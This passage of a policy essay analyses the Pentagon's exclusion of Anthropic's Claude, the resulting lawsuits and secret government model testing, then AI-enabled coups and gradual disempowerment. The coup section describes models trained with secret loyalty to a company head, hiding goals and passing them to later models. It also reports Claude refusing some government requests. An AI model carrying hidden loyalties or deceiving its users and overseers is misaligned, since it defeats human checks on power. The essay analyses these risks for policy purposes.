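On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Hegseth did not carry out the second threat. The government has mostly used the act to get existing products sooner, so it is uncertain whether a court would have let him use it to change a product's terms.

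Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

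Michael gave the formal justification later, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first, from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Companies can challenge the use of the second law only in the federal appeals court in Washington.

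On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued an injunction blocking Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. By mid-April, senior White House officials were discussing cooperation with Amodei on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it.

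The appeals court in Washington was less willing to intervene, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtained AI in the middle of a war. The United States was by then fighting Iran. The two decisions left Anthropic free to sell to most of the government but shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

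Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, contrary to the warning in Michael's memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The 2010 law gave Hegseth no basis for banning all dealings between Anthropic and defence contractors. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand.

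A month later the appeals court reached nearly the opposite result. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had ample support for excluding Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought motive irrelevant under the 2018 law.

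| Question | California district court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 2010 law on military systems | 2018 supply-chain act |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
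| Result | Orders and designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The different wording of the laws explains why the courts disagreed about motive, but not why they disagreed about the facts. Katsas said he did not dispute Lin's reading of the 2010 law. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had expanded its business with the company during those years. The Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed, so Katsas saw no sign that the campaigning had caused the exclusion.

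Lin had considered the same argument. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for two years without trouble, and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The refusal and the publicity came within weeks of each other, so the timing fits either account. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk, which is hard to read as a complaint about contract terms.

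Lin's account also makes the majority's examples look weaker. The one refusal she described in detail involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the national security version. The argument about the operation abroad began when an unnamed Anthropic executive brought up the operation with another software company. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection.

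Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She would have limited "manipulate" to hostile or deceptive acts, like the sabotage that the 2018 law mentions beside it. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that the ruling could cover a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay, though no official has yet tried to use it that way.

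Unlike Truman when he seized the steel mills, Hegseth could cite a statute, and its wording was so broad that two judges thought it covered an American company's openly stated safety rules.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, Lin's order became a permanent injunction. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while other agencies may use Claude.

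Anthropic had feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures took full effect. It has done well anyway, and the majority cited reports that investors valued it at over $900 billion. Smaller companies might not survive this, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

### How much China had to do with it

The government's supply-chain powers grew out of fear of foreign rivals. Congress passed the 2010 law because global supply chains had made military computers vulnerable, and the government has used supply-chain powers against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company (Howard and Lerman, 2026, *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*). The orders against Anthropic had more to do with domestic politics. Trump and Hegseth complained about the company's ideology and about a private veto over the armed forces, and did not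 mention China when they announced the orders.

The dispute also reached a crisis just before the war with Iran, and the appeals court cited the fighting when it refused a stay. By the timing test used for the Cold War, the case is therefore weak evidence about arms races.

Rivalry with China may still have made the dispute worse, because an official who believes that AI will decide the next war has less patience with a supplier who sets conditions. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so the Pentagon did not need Claude to keep up with China. One of those vendors, OpenAI, says that its own Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet the Pentagon has not designated OpenAI a risk. Either OpenAI's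 limits are weaker than they sound, or the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's public defiance than to its limits.

### Two models offline for 18 days

An export-control order from the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline from 12 June to 30 June 2026. In one respect this was a heavier intervention than Hegseth's, because it stopped the models from running at all, whereas the Pentagon had restricted who could use Claude.

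Export law gives officials unusual freedom. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, as it did in 2022 when it told Nvidia to get permission before selling its most advanced AI chips to China. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets judges overturn arbitrary agency decisions, and Lin relied on it in ruling against the Pentagon, but Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from most of that act. A company can still claim that an export order violates the constitution or exceeds the statute, but it loses the most useful argument, that the order is arbitrary.

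The order also lasted only 18 days, so it could easily have ended before any judge ruled on it. Lin moved quickly in March, but her injunction still came 17 days after Anthropic's complaint. The models came back, so this does not count as a lasting loss, although every AI company now knows that the government can take a product off the market at short notice.

Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so their use here ties this episode to those rivals more closely than the Pentagon's dispute was. The choice of law is weaker evidence of what worried officials. The United States has no general licensing system for AI models, so an official who thought a model too dangerous for anyone to use would have to use a law written for another purpose, and export law is one of the few that works fast. Anthropic was also suing the administration in two courts at the time. Rivalry,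 safety and politics could each have led to the same order, so Congress has good reason to pass a law requiring officials to state which danger they are acting on.

### Tests that the public cannot see

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. It provides for voluntary testing of advanced models, run by the NSA. The government has not published the accompanying framework for model releases.

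Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. The NSA employs many of the country's best specialists in breaking into computers, and a published account of what a model can attack would help criminals as well as China. The order responds to cyber risk from any source, so the race explains only part of it. The order is also far narrower than the Atomic Energy Act, which made whole fields of research secret from the moment the work was created. AI researchers still publish a great deal, and companies sell their best models to the public.

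Companies may find it hard to refuse "voluntary" testing, because the government that invites them to submit their models also buys their products, controls their exports, and has shown that it can harm a company that refuses a request. Without the text of the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials can delay a release, what a company has to prove, or whether rival companies get the same treatment. Congress could give the testing to a civilian body instead. OpenAI has suggested the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would at least separate the tests from an agency that copied Americans' telegrams for decades.

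Private ownership makes this secrecy harder to undo than Cold War secrecy. Researchers could eventually request many secret Cold War documents because the government owned them. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to an AI company's internal files, and it exempts trade secrets that companies give to agencies. The public might therefore be unable to read any record of a decision about a dangerous model, even 25 years later.

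Members of Congress also have to ask for information about what advanced models can do. On 30 November two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and intelligence officials. They wanted to know whether advanced models might break encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

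Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* reports that another executive order now requires contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information. If so, the White House could learn of an inquiry before Congress had its answers, and companies that depend on government contracts would have reason to be careful about what they told Congress. The order would affect oversight of all contractors and has no obvious connection to China.

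### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, as did Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Five days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

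The promises in the accord are about safety and would make as much sense if China had no AI industry, but rivalry with China seems to have influenced their form. Trump has cited it as a reason not to slow companies down, which is also an argument against binding rules. President Biden had gone further in October 2023, when he issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In this case, the president who talked more about winning the race used less compulsion, contrary to what the second link predicts.

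But an informal arrangement may leave officials with more discretion than a law would. A statute would define what the Super Intelligence Force may demand, and a company could sue if it asked for more. Without a statute, its influence depends on what the executive branch can already offer or withhold, such as contracts, export licences and government investment. If the head of American intelligence phones a company executive with a request, the executive may comply, leaving no order for a judge to review. Anthropic's case reached the courts only because Trump and Hegseth put their demands in writing and posted them online.

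Some people want the president to declare a national emergency over AI. The effect would depend on which statutes he invoked. The most widely used emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers dealings with foreigners and their property. It could restrict foreign customers or investors, but it would be a poor basis for taking over an American laboratory. Presidents already have some of this power, because they have kept an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in force since 2015 and another over foreign communications technology since 2019. A new declaration would therefore add little legal power against China. The greater risk is that it would make other unilateral measures look normal. It would also probably be hard to end, since presidents have renewed earlier emergencies year after year.

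### Vetting the people who build the models

Staff vetting is the restriction that follows most directly from rivalry with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays argued for a state-led race to superintelligence, wanted the researchers involved to undergo severe vetting, hold security clearances, work in secure rooms and accept limits on their freedom to leave. Others have proposed keeping foreign nationals, especially Chinese citizens, away from the most valuable code and data.

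At least one serious theft has occurred. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and an engineer at Google, with copying confidential files about the company's AI computers while he was involved with technology firms in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Like the Klaus Fuchs case, this one justifies controlling access to secrets, but it provides little evidence about whether the government should investigate everyone who shares the thief's nationality.

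The US government could start restricting which foreign researchers work on advanced AI without a new law. Export rules already treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If the Commerce Department applied this rule widely to advanced AI, companies would need licences for some of their researchers. Permanent residents are exempt, so the requirement would affect people on temporary visas, who cannot vote and can lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs.

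A broad ban would also damage the American effort. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. In 1950, early in the Cold War, the army withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because it suspected him of communist ties. The government held him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the effort to develop its missiles.

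The US Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to catch spies and people stealing technology, but many of its cases concerned scientists accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding. Several prosecutions collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022 after complaints that it cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent.

No American law requires general loyalty checks at AI companies, and even a strict system would cover far fewer people than the loyalty tests of the 1950s did. A narrower alternative is for the government to clear only the staff who handle its secrets, as it does for Anthropic's classified work. Britain's 1948 checks for communists were similarly limited, mostly to people in secret work.

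Clearances could harm public debate more than their small number suggests. Most of the people who can judge whether an advanced model is dangerous work for the companies that build such models. If they needed a clearance to keep their jobs, an official could end a career over unwelcome advice, as the Atomic Energy Commission did to Oppenheimer. So far they can speak openly. In the Anthropic case, 38 people from major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the appeals court, although their employers compete with it.

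### Congress, the states and the 2026 elections

The courts have acted much faster than they did in the 1950s. The engineer William Greene waited six years to win his case, while Anthropic won an injunction in 17 days, and the government resumed talks with the company soon afterwards. But Anthropic is rich and had the support of former judges, retired officers and much of its industry. A researcher who lost a clearance would find such help far harder to get.

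Congress has done more to block new limits on the states than to limit the president. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress has not narrowed the 2018 supply-chain act or defined what the Super Intelligence Force may do. OpenAI says it would support legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, which would move the argument between Amodei and Hegseth to Congress, where it belongs. If Congress had banned or expressly allowed mass surveillance with AI, neither a company nor a defence secretary would have had to settle the matter in a contract.

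The states have been more active. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, and the company called the suit unfair. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that a patchwork of rules would hold American companies back in their competition with China. He used the race with China as an argument for weakening a check on AI companies, much as the third link predicts. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California still enforces its own.

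The Republicans' defeat in the November elections is only weak evidence of public control over AI, because the next Congress cannot infer from a vote against the president's party what voters want done about the Pentagon's contracts or the NSA's tests. Members who want to investigate either will first have to find out what the government has agreed with the companies.

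## Whether the winner's AI would itself concentrate power

Nuclear weapons gave American presidents sole control over starting a nuclear war, but very little help in governing Americans. To collect taxes or break a strike, a president still needed officials, police and soldiers, some of whom might refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so the government that won the race could gain a tool for ruling its own people as well as a weapon against its rivals.

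The winner's AI could concentrate power suddenly, if a few people controlled a system strong enough to defeat everyone else, or slowly, if rulers stopped needing their citizens' work.

### The argument in *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence would endanger democracy as well as peace. This part of their argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
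2. A system that could defeat a rival superpower could also defeat any opponent at home, including the rest of the government.
3. Only a few people would control it. They might run a company or a government project, or belong to the security agencies.
4. Those people could ignore Congress and the courts or stage a coup, so democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence.
5. A race makes this worse, because the builders have to work quickly and in secret, without public input.

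Katzke and Futerman take step 1 from the advocates of racing and do not claim that it is true. Their argument does not apply to anyone who rejects step 1, but rejecting it also means giving up the main reason to race.

Their shorter version, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), raises the question of how courts could enforce a ruling against an agency that controlled superintelligence. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, it had no troops to enforce the ruling, but he returned the mills. He depended on officials, legislators and voters who might have turned against him if he had refused. A president who did not need their support would have less reason to obey.

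Step 2 needs an argument, but the shorter version treats it as true by definition. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet this gave Truman no extra power over Congress, which passed the Taft-Hartley Act over his veto in 1947. Similarly, an AI that could find every Chinese submarine might win a war and still be useless for policing an American city. The step holds only if the military advantage comes from a general ability to plan, hack, persuade and run machines, which the AI's controllers could use against anyone. The leading companies are trying to build AI of that kind, so the step is plausible.

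Katzke and Futerman also draw on a 2024 essay by Daniel Deudney, a scholar of international relations, and Devanshu Singh. Deudney's earlier work revived the old republican idea that people are in danger both when nobody restrains violence between them and when one authority can use violence without restraint. A republic tries to avoid both dangers by dividing power among bodies that can check one another. Superintelligence might be so powerful that no such check would be credible, in which case the best available outcome would be an enlightened despot.

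On the republican view, people who depend on a ruler's goodwill are not free, however well the ruler treats them, so even a benevolent controller would not solve the problem. This objection is harder to answer than a warning about bad leaders, because choosing better leaders would not resolve it.

### Coups without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains in more detail how a few people could use AI against their own government. Anyone planning a coup today has to win over soldiers, and each soldier has to guess what the others will do. In established democracies, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal, so coups are rare. Autonomous weapons that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle. The plotter might not need many such weapons, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not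 intervene.

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could give someone this much power:

- **Open loyalty.** Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and the designers might never settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could train its models to serve him while they appear to serve their users. If AI systems did most of the company's research, no employee would need to know. Each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next, until some of them controlled weapons.
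- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, political strategy or weapons design.

All three require AI far more capable than today's, and replacing soldiers also requires much better robots. Secret loyalty has the most direct evidence, because researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought calls the deception in current systems basic and easy to discover, but expects it to be harder to detect if the company under inspection has much better AI than the inspectors.

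The people in a chain of command have mattered even in the United States. James Schlesinger, by his own account, told commanders in 1974 to check unusual orders with him. This precaution made sense only because people stood between Nixon and the weapons. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about weapons that would remove such people from the chain of command.

An arms race makes an AI-enabled coup more likely mainly because a military that fears falling behind will deploy autonomous weapons sooner and test them less. Officials who object that someone might turn the weapons on the government will find it harder to persuade their colleagues, because that has never happened and the rival is real.

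### Ruling without taxpayers

Democracy could also weaken without anyone planning to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their people partly because they can't run a country without their help. This dependence may be a stronger check on rulers than elections, which are more visible. The table lists the three forms of dependence discussed in the paper.

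| What the state needs | How it restrains rulers now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Rulers benefit from educated, productive workers | Profits from AI replace wages as the main source of tax |
| Police, spies and soldiers | They can refuse orders or let others overthrow the government | Machines do the watching and fighting |
| Officials and judges | They use human judgment when they apply the law | AI drafts and interprets laws that citizens can't follow |

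If people have sometimes won rights in exchange for military service and taxes, a state that needs neither from them has less reason to grant or keep those rights. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states as one of the pressures to stop relying on people, because a country that keeps them in its army and administration may fall behind one that replaces them with AI. Even if neither of two evenly matched rivals wins the race, both could automate their governments, and citizens of both could lose influence.

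Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. A government that doesn't tax its citizens faces fewer demands for a say in how it spends the money, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI before this happens, overstates the comparison by wrongly saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend a good deal on their citizens, who still cannot vote their rulers out. The oil states are therefore better evidence that people would lose political power than that governments would let them starve.

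Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Others dispute their result, but it suggests that many oil-rich autocracies would have been autocracies without oil.

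Retired people also count against a simple version of the theory. They do little paid work and no military service, yet they receive large public pensions, which politicians are afraid to cut because retired people vote in large numbers. Votes can therefore protect people whose labour the state does not need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes matter only while officials and soldiers enforce election results, and that pensioners have working relatives who expect pensions of their own. Nobody has observed a democracy in which hardly anyone's work was needed, so the example of pensioners cannot settle the question.

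Governments are still a long way from this point. Workers receive around 60 per cent of American national output, and income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, most of it from wages. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under an economy concentrated by AI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. That seems fair for the near future, but it becomes harder to defend the longer one expects AI to keep improving.

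### The Stasi's payroll

AI could take over surveillance before it can replace soldiers. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, reports that in 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people. That is one employee for every 180 people, or one for every 59 if informers are included. The Soviet KGB had one employee for every 595 people in 1990.

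The table shows how many people it would take to watch a population of 340 million, roughly that of the United States, at the same ratios.

| Group | People per member | Members needed for 340 million |
|---|---|---|
| KGB employees | 595 | 570,000 |
| Stasi employees | 180 | 1.9 million |
| Stasi informers | 87 | 3.9 million |
| Stasi employees and informers | 59 | 5.8 million |

The FBI has fewer than 40,000 employees. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the Stasi also spied abroad, guarded politicians and checked passports. The number of informers is also an estimate. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives an earlier figure of 174,000, which would make the combined ratio one in 62.

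Much of the Stasi's work was listening, reading and filing. It left 111 kilometres of records, including informers' reports and summaries of tapped conversations, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives*. A person had to write each summary, and the NSA likewise needed analysts to work through the telegrams it collected.

Employing 1.9 million full-time secret police at $100,000 each would cost the United States $190 billion a year. Suppose instead that the government could record the roughly 20,000 words each person says and writes in a day, and that an AI model could read 750,000 words for a dollar. Reading the words would then cost about $10 a year per person, or about $3.3 billion for the whole population. The word count and the price are assumptions, and collecting and storing the recordings would add to the cost. But even ten times as much, $33 billion, would be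 less than a fifth of the police payroll. Using software would also remove the need for clerks, who might tell a newspaper what they had read.

Cheap surveillance alone would not have saved East Germany's rulers, who already had plenty of information. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The security forces did not shoot, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. By January the government had to dissolve the Stasi. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with good enough AI could predict such protests and stop them before they grew. That might work against a small group of organisers, but once the crowd was in the street, the regime needed men willing to fire on it. Machines would change that only if they could replace those men.

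### If nobody wins outright

Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if military power leapt ahead very quickly and the system could stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. The second condition is especially hard to meet because missiles from a single surviving submarine could still destroy American cities. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive power into more hands.

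If progress is gradual, Katzke and Futerman expect knowledge to spread across borders, so that other states can keep up without leading the field. Some evidence supports this. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced key parts of OpenAI's newest model within about two months of its release. Forethought notes that three companies had topped the rankings on a test of hard science questions by April 2025.

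Progress might accelerate sharply if AI systems take over the research that improves them, and the first company to automate its research could pull away from the rest. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance of such an acceleration within five years. That is one researcher's guess, but even if the chance is much lower, legislatures could have little time to prepare.

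A balance between countries would give democracy only limited protection, because it would not create a balance inside each of them. The United States and China could have equally good AI, and neither could conquer the other, while each government became far stronger than its own citizens. A president facing a protest in Ohio would be no stronger for having a military advantage over China. The danger at home therefore requires a weaker assumption than the one Katzke and Futerman borrow from the advocates of racing. It requires only that officials or company heads get much better AI than the people who are supposed to check them.

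*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* offers a more hopeful view of AI systems that seek wealth for themselves. Its argument is that people could flee from one greedy system to a rival, which would limit how much any system took. Even a monopolist would want people to stay productive, because it would live off their output. The same reasoning applies to human rulers with powerful AI. It holds as long as people produce something worth taking, but fails if machines produce nearly everything, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

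### Rules for the model and its owners

An AI system might refuse to help with a coup, as a good soldier would. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay from the California Law Review, describes Anthropic's rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The essay expresses doubt that a company's ethics will survive commercial pressure.

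A deeper problem is that Anthropic wrote the rule, trains the model to follow it and could change both. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on whether AI companies can bind themselves, cites the Greek historian Polybius on why the Roman republic was stable. Rome's consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each block the others, so even people who were not virtuous would have struggled to become tyrants. By that standard, a company's promise is not yet a check if the company can rewrite it.

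The rule could still be useful, because a chief executive who wanted to remove it would probably need engineers to retrain the model, and some of them might object or tell the public. This protection disappears if AI systems replace the engineers, so Forethought wants developers to guard the training process against their own senior executives.

Buyers may also not want a model that will refuse a president's illegal orders, and Claude's refusals counted against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Such a model will also refuse some orders by mistake, which gives military buyers good reason to dislike it. But if they always choose the most obedient system, they will end up with the kind that makes a coup easiest.

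Laws could help before that happens. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, check models for secret loyalties and make sure no one person can command enough machines to seize power. Congress could put the supplier requirement and the limit on command into the defence budget now, while people still staff the army and would enforce them. Once machines had replaced most soldiers, a president who ignored the law would have far less to fear. Researchers have only begun to work out the details. Lawfare published an agenda for a working group on AI constitutionalism, the study of limits on the people who control frontier models, and it consists mostly of questions.

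### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both argued in 2024 that democracy would be in greater danger if an authoritarian state took the lead in AI. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that democracies could survive falling behind in a single technology such as stealth aircraft, but not in superintelligence. He says a lead would allow time to make superintelligence safe and let the United States build a system to stop it from spreading. He trusts the American constitution to keep the winner in check.

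Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position the United States and its allies enjoyed when the Soviet Union collapsed. He did not think AI would favour democracy by itself, because it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He thought democracies would have to work for that outcome.

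Aschenbrenner's argument has considerable merit. China's ruling party already governs without independent courts or competitive elections that could stop it from using superintelligence against its own people or its neighbours. If some state is going to dominate, it is better that it start with a free press and an opposition. Earlier arms races also support his argument up to a point, because countries with strong courts and parties usually kept them. But those institutions worked because rulers needed the cooperation of officials, soldiers and voters. An AI that removed that need would weaken the institutions his argument relies on.

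A small calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with invented values. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back, and let W be the value of racing alone, which they set at 2. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth Wp + (1 − p). Holding back is the better choice when

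p > 1 / (11 − W)

When W is 2, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. When W is 9, that chance must be greater than one in two. When W is 10 or more, holding back is never the better choice.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei in effect think that W is high. The danger to democracy at home, the risk of war and the risk of losing control of the system are all reasons to think it is lower. But Katzke and Futerman's value of 2 expresses their conclusion and is not evidence for it. Their case also depends on p. If China refused any agreement that outsiders could check, p might be close to zero, and by their own numbers the United States should race despite the danger to its democracy.

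### Leaving it to the companies

Company heads could also abuse superintelligence if private companies controlled it instead of a government. In 2017, according to Reason (2026), OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk to oppose a company structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to". Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely source of secret loyalties. The public does not elect these leaders, and may not know how capable a model is while it stays inside the company.

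AI companies have no police, courts or army, and the government doesn't have their models. Anyone on either side who wants both needs the other side's help, and Anthropic showed in February 2026 that a company can refuse. Having several companies is safer in one respect, because no chief executive has a monopoly, but it also makes refusal less effective, because a defence secretary can buy from a competitor instead.

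The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that America should compete through this variety, because China cannot copy it without losing political control and will always be better at centralisation. It is doubtful that China will always be better at centralisation, since the United States centralised the Manhattan Project and built the bomb well before anyone else. But variety might be worth keeping for the sake of democracy even if it slowed the country down.

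Some government involvement is probably unavoidable, since advanced models can help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that fears about these risks are moving control of the most capable AI towards intelligence agencies and political appointees. He accepts that the risks are real, and wants to divide the new powers between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies. The United States has done little of this so far, and the NSA still runs the government's tests of advanced models.
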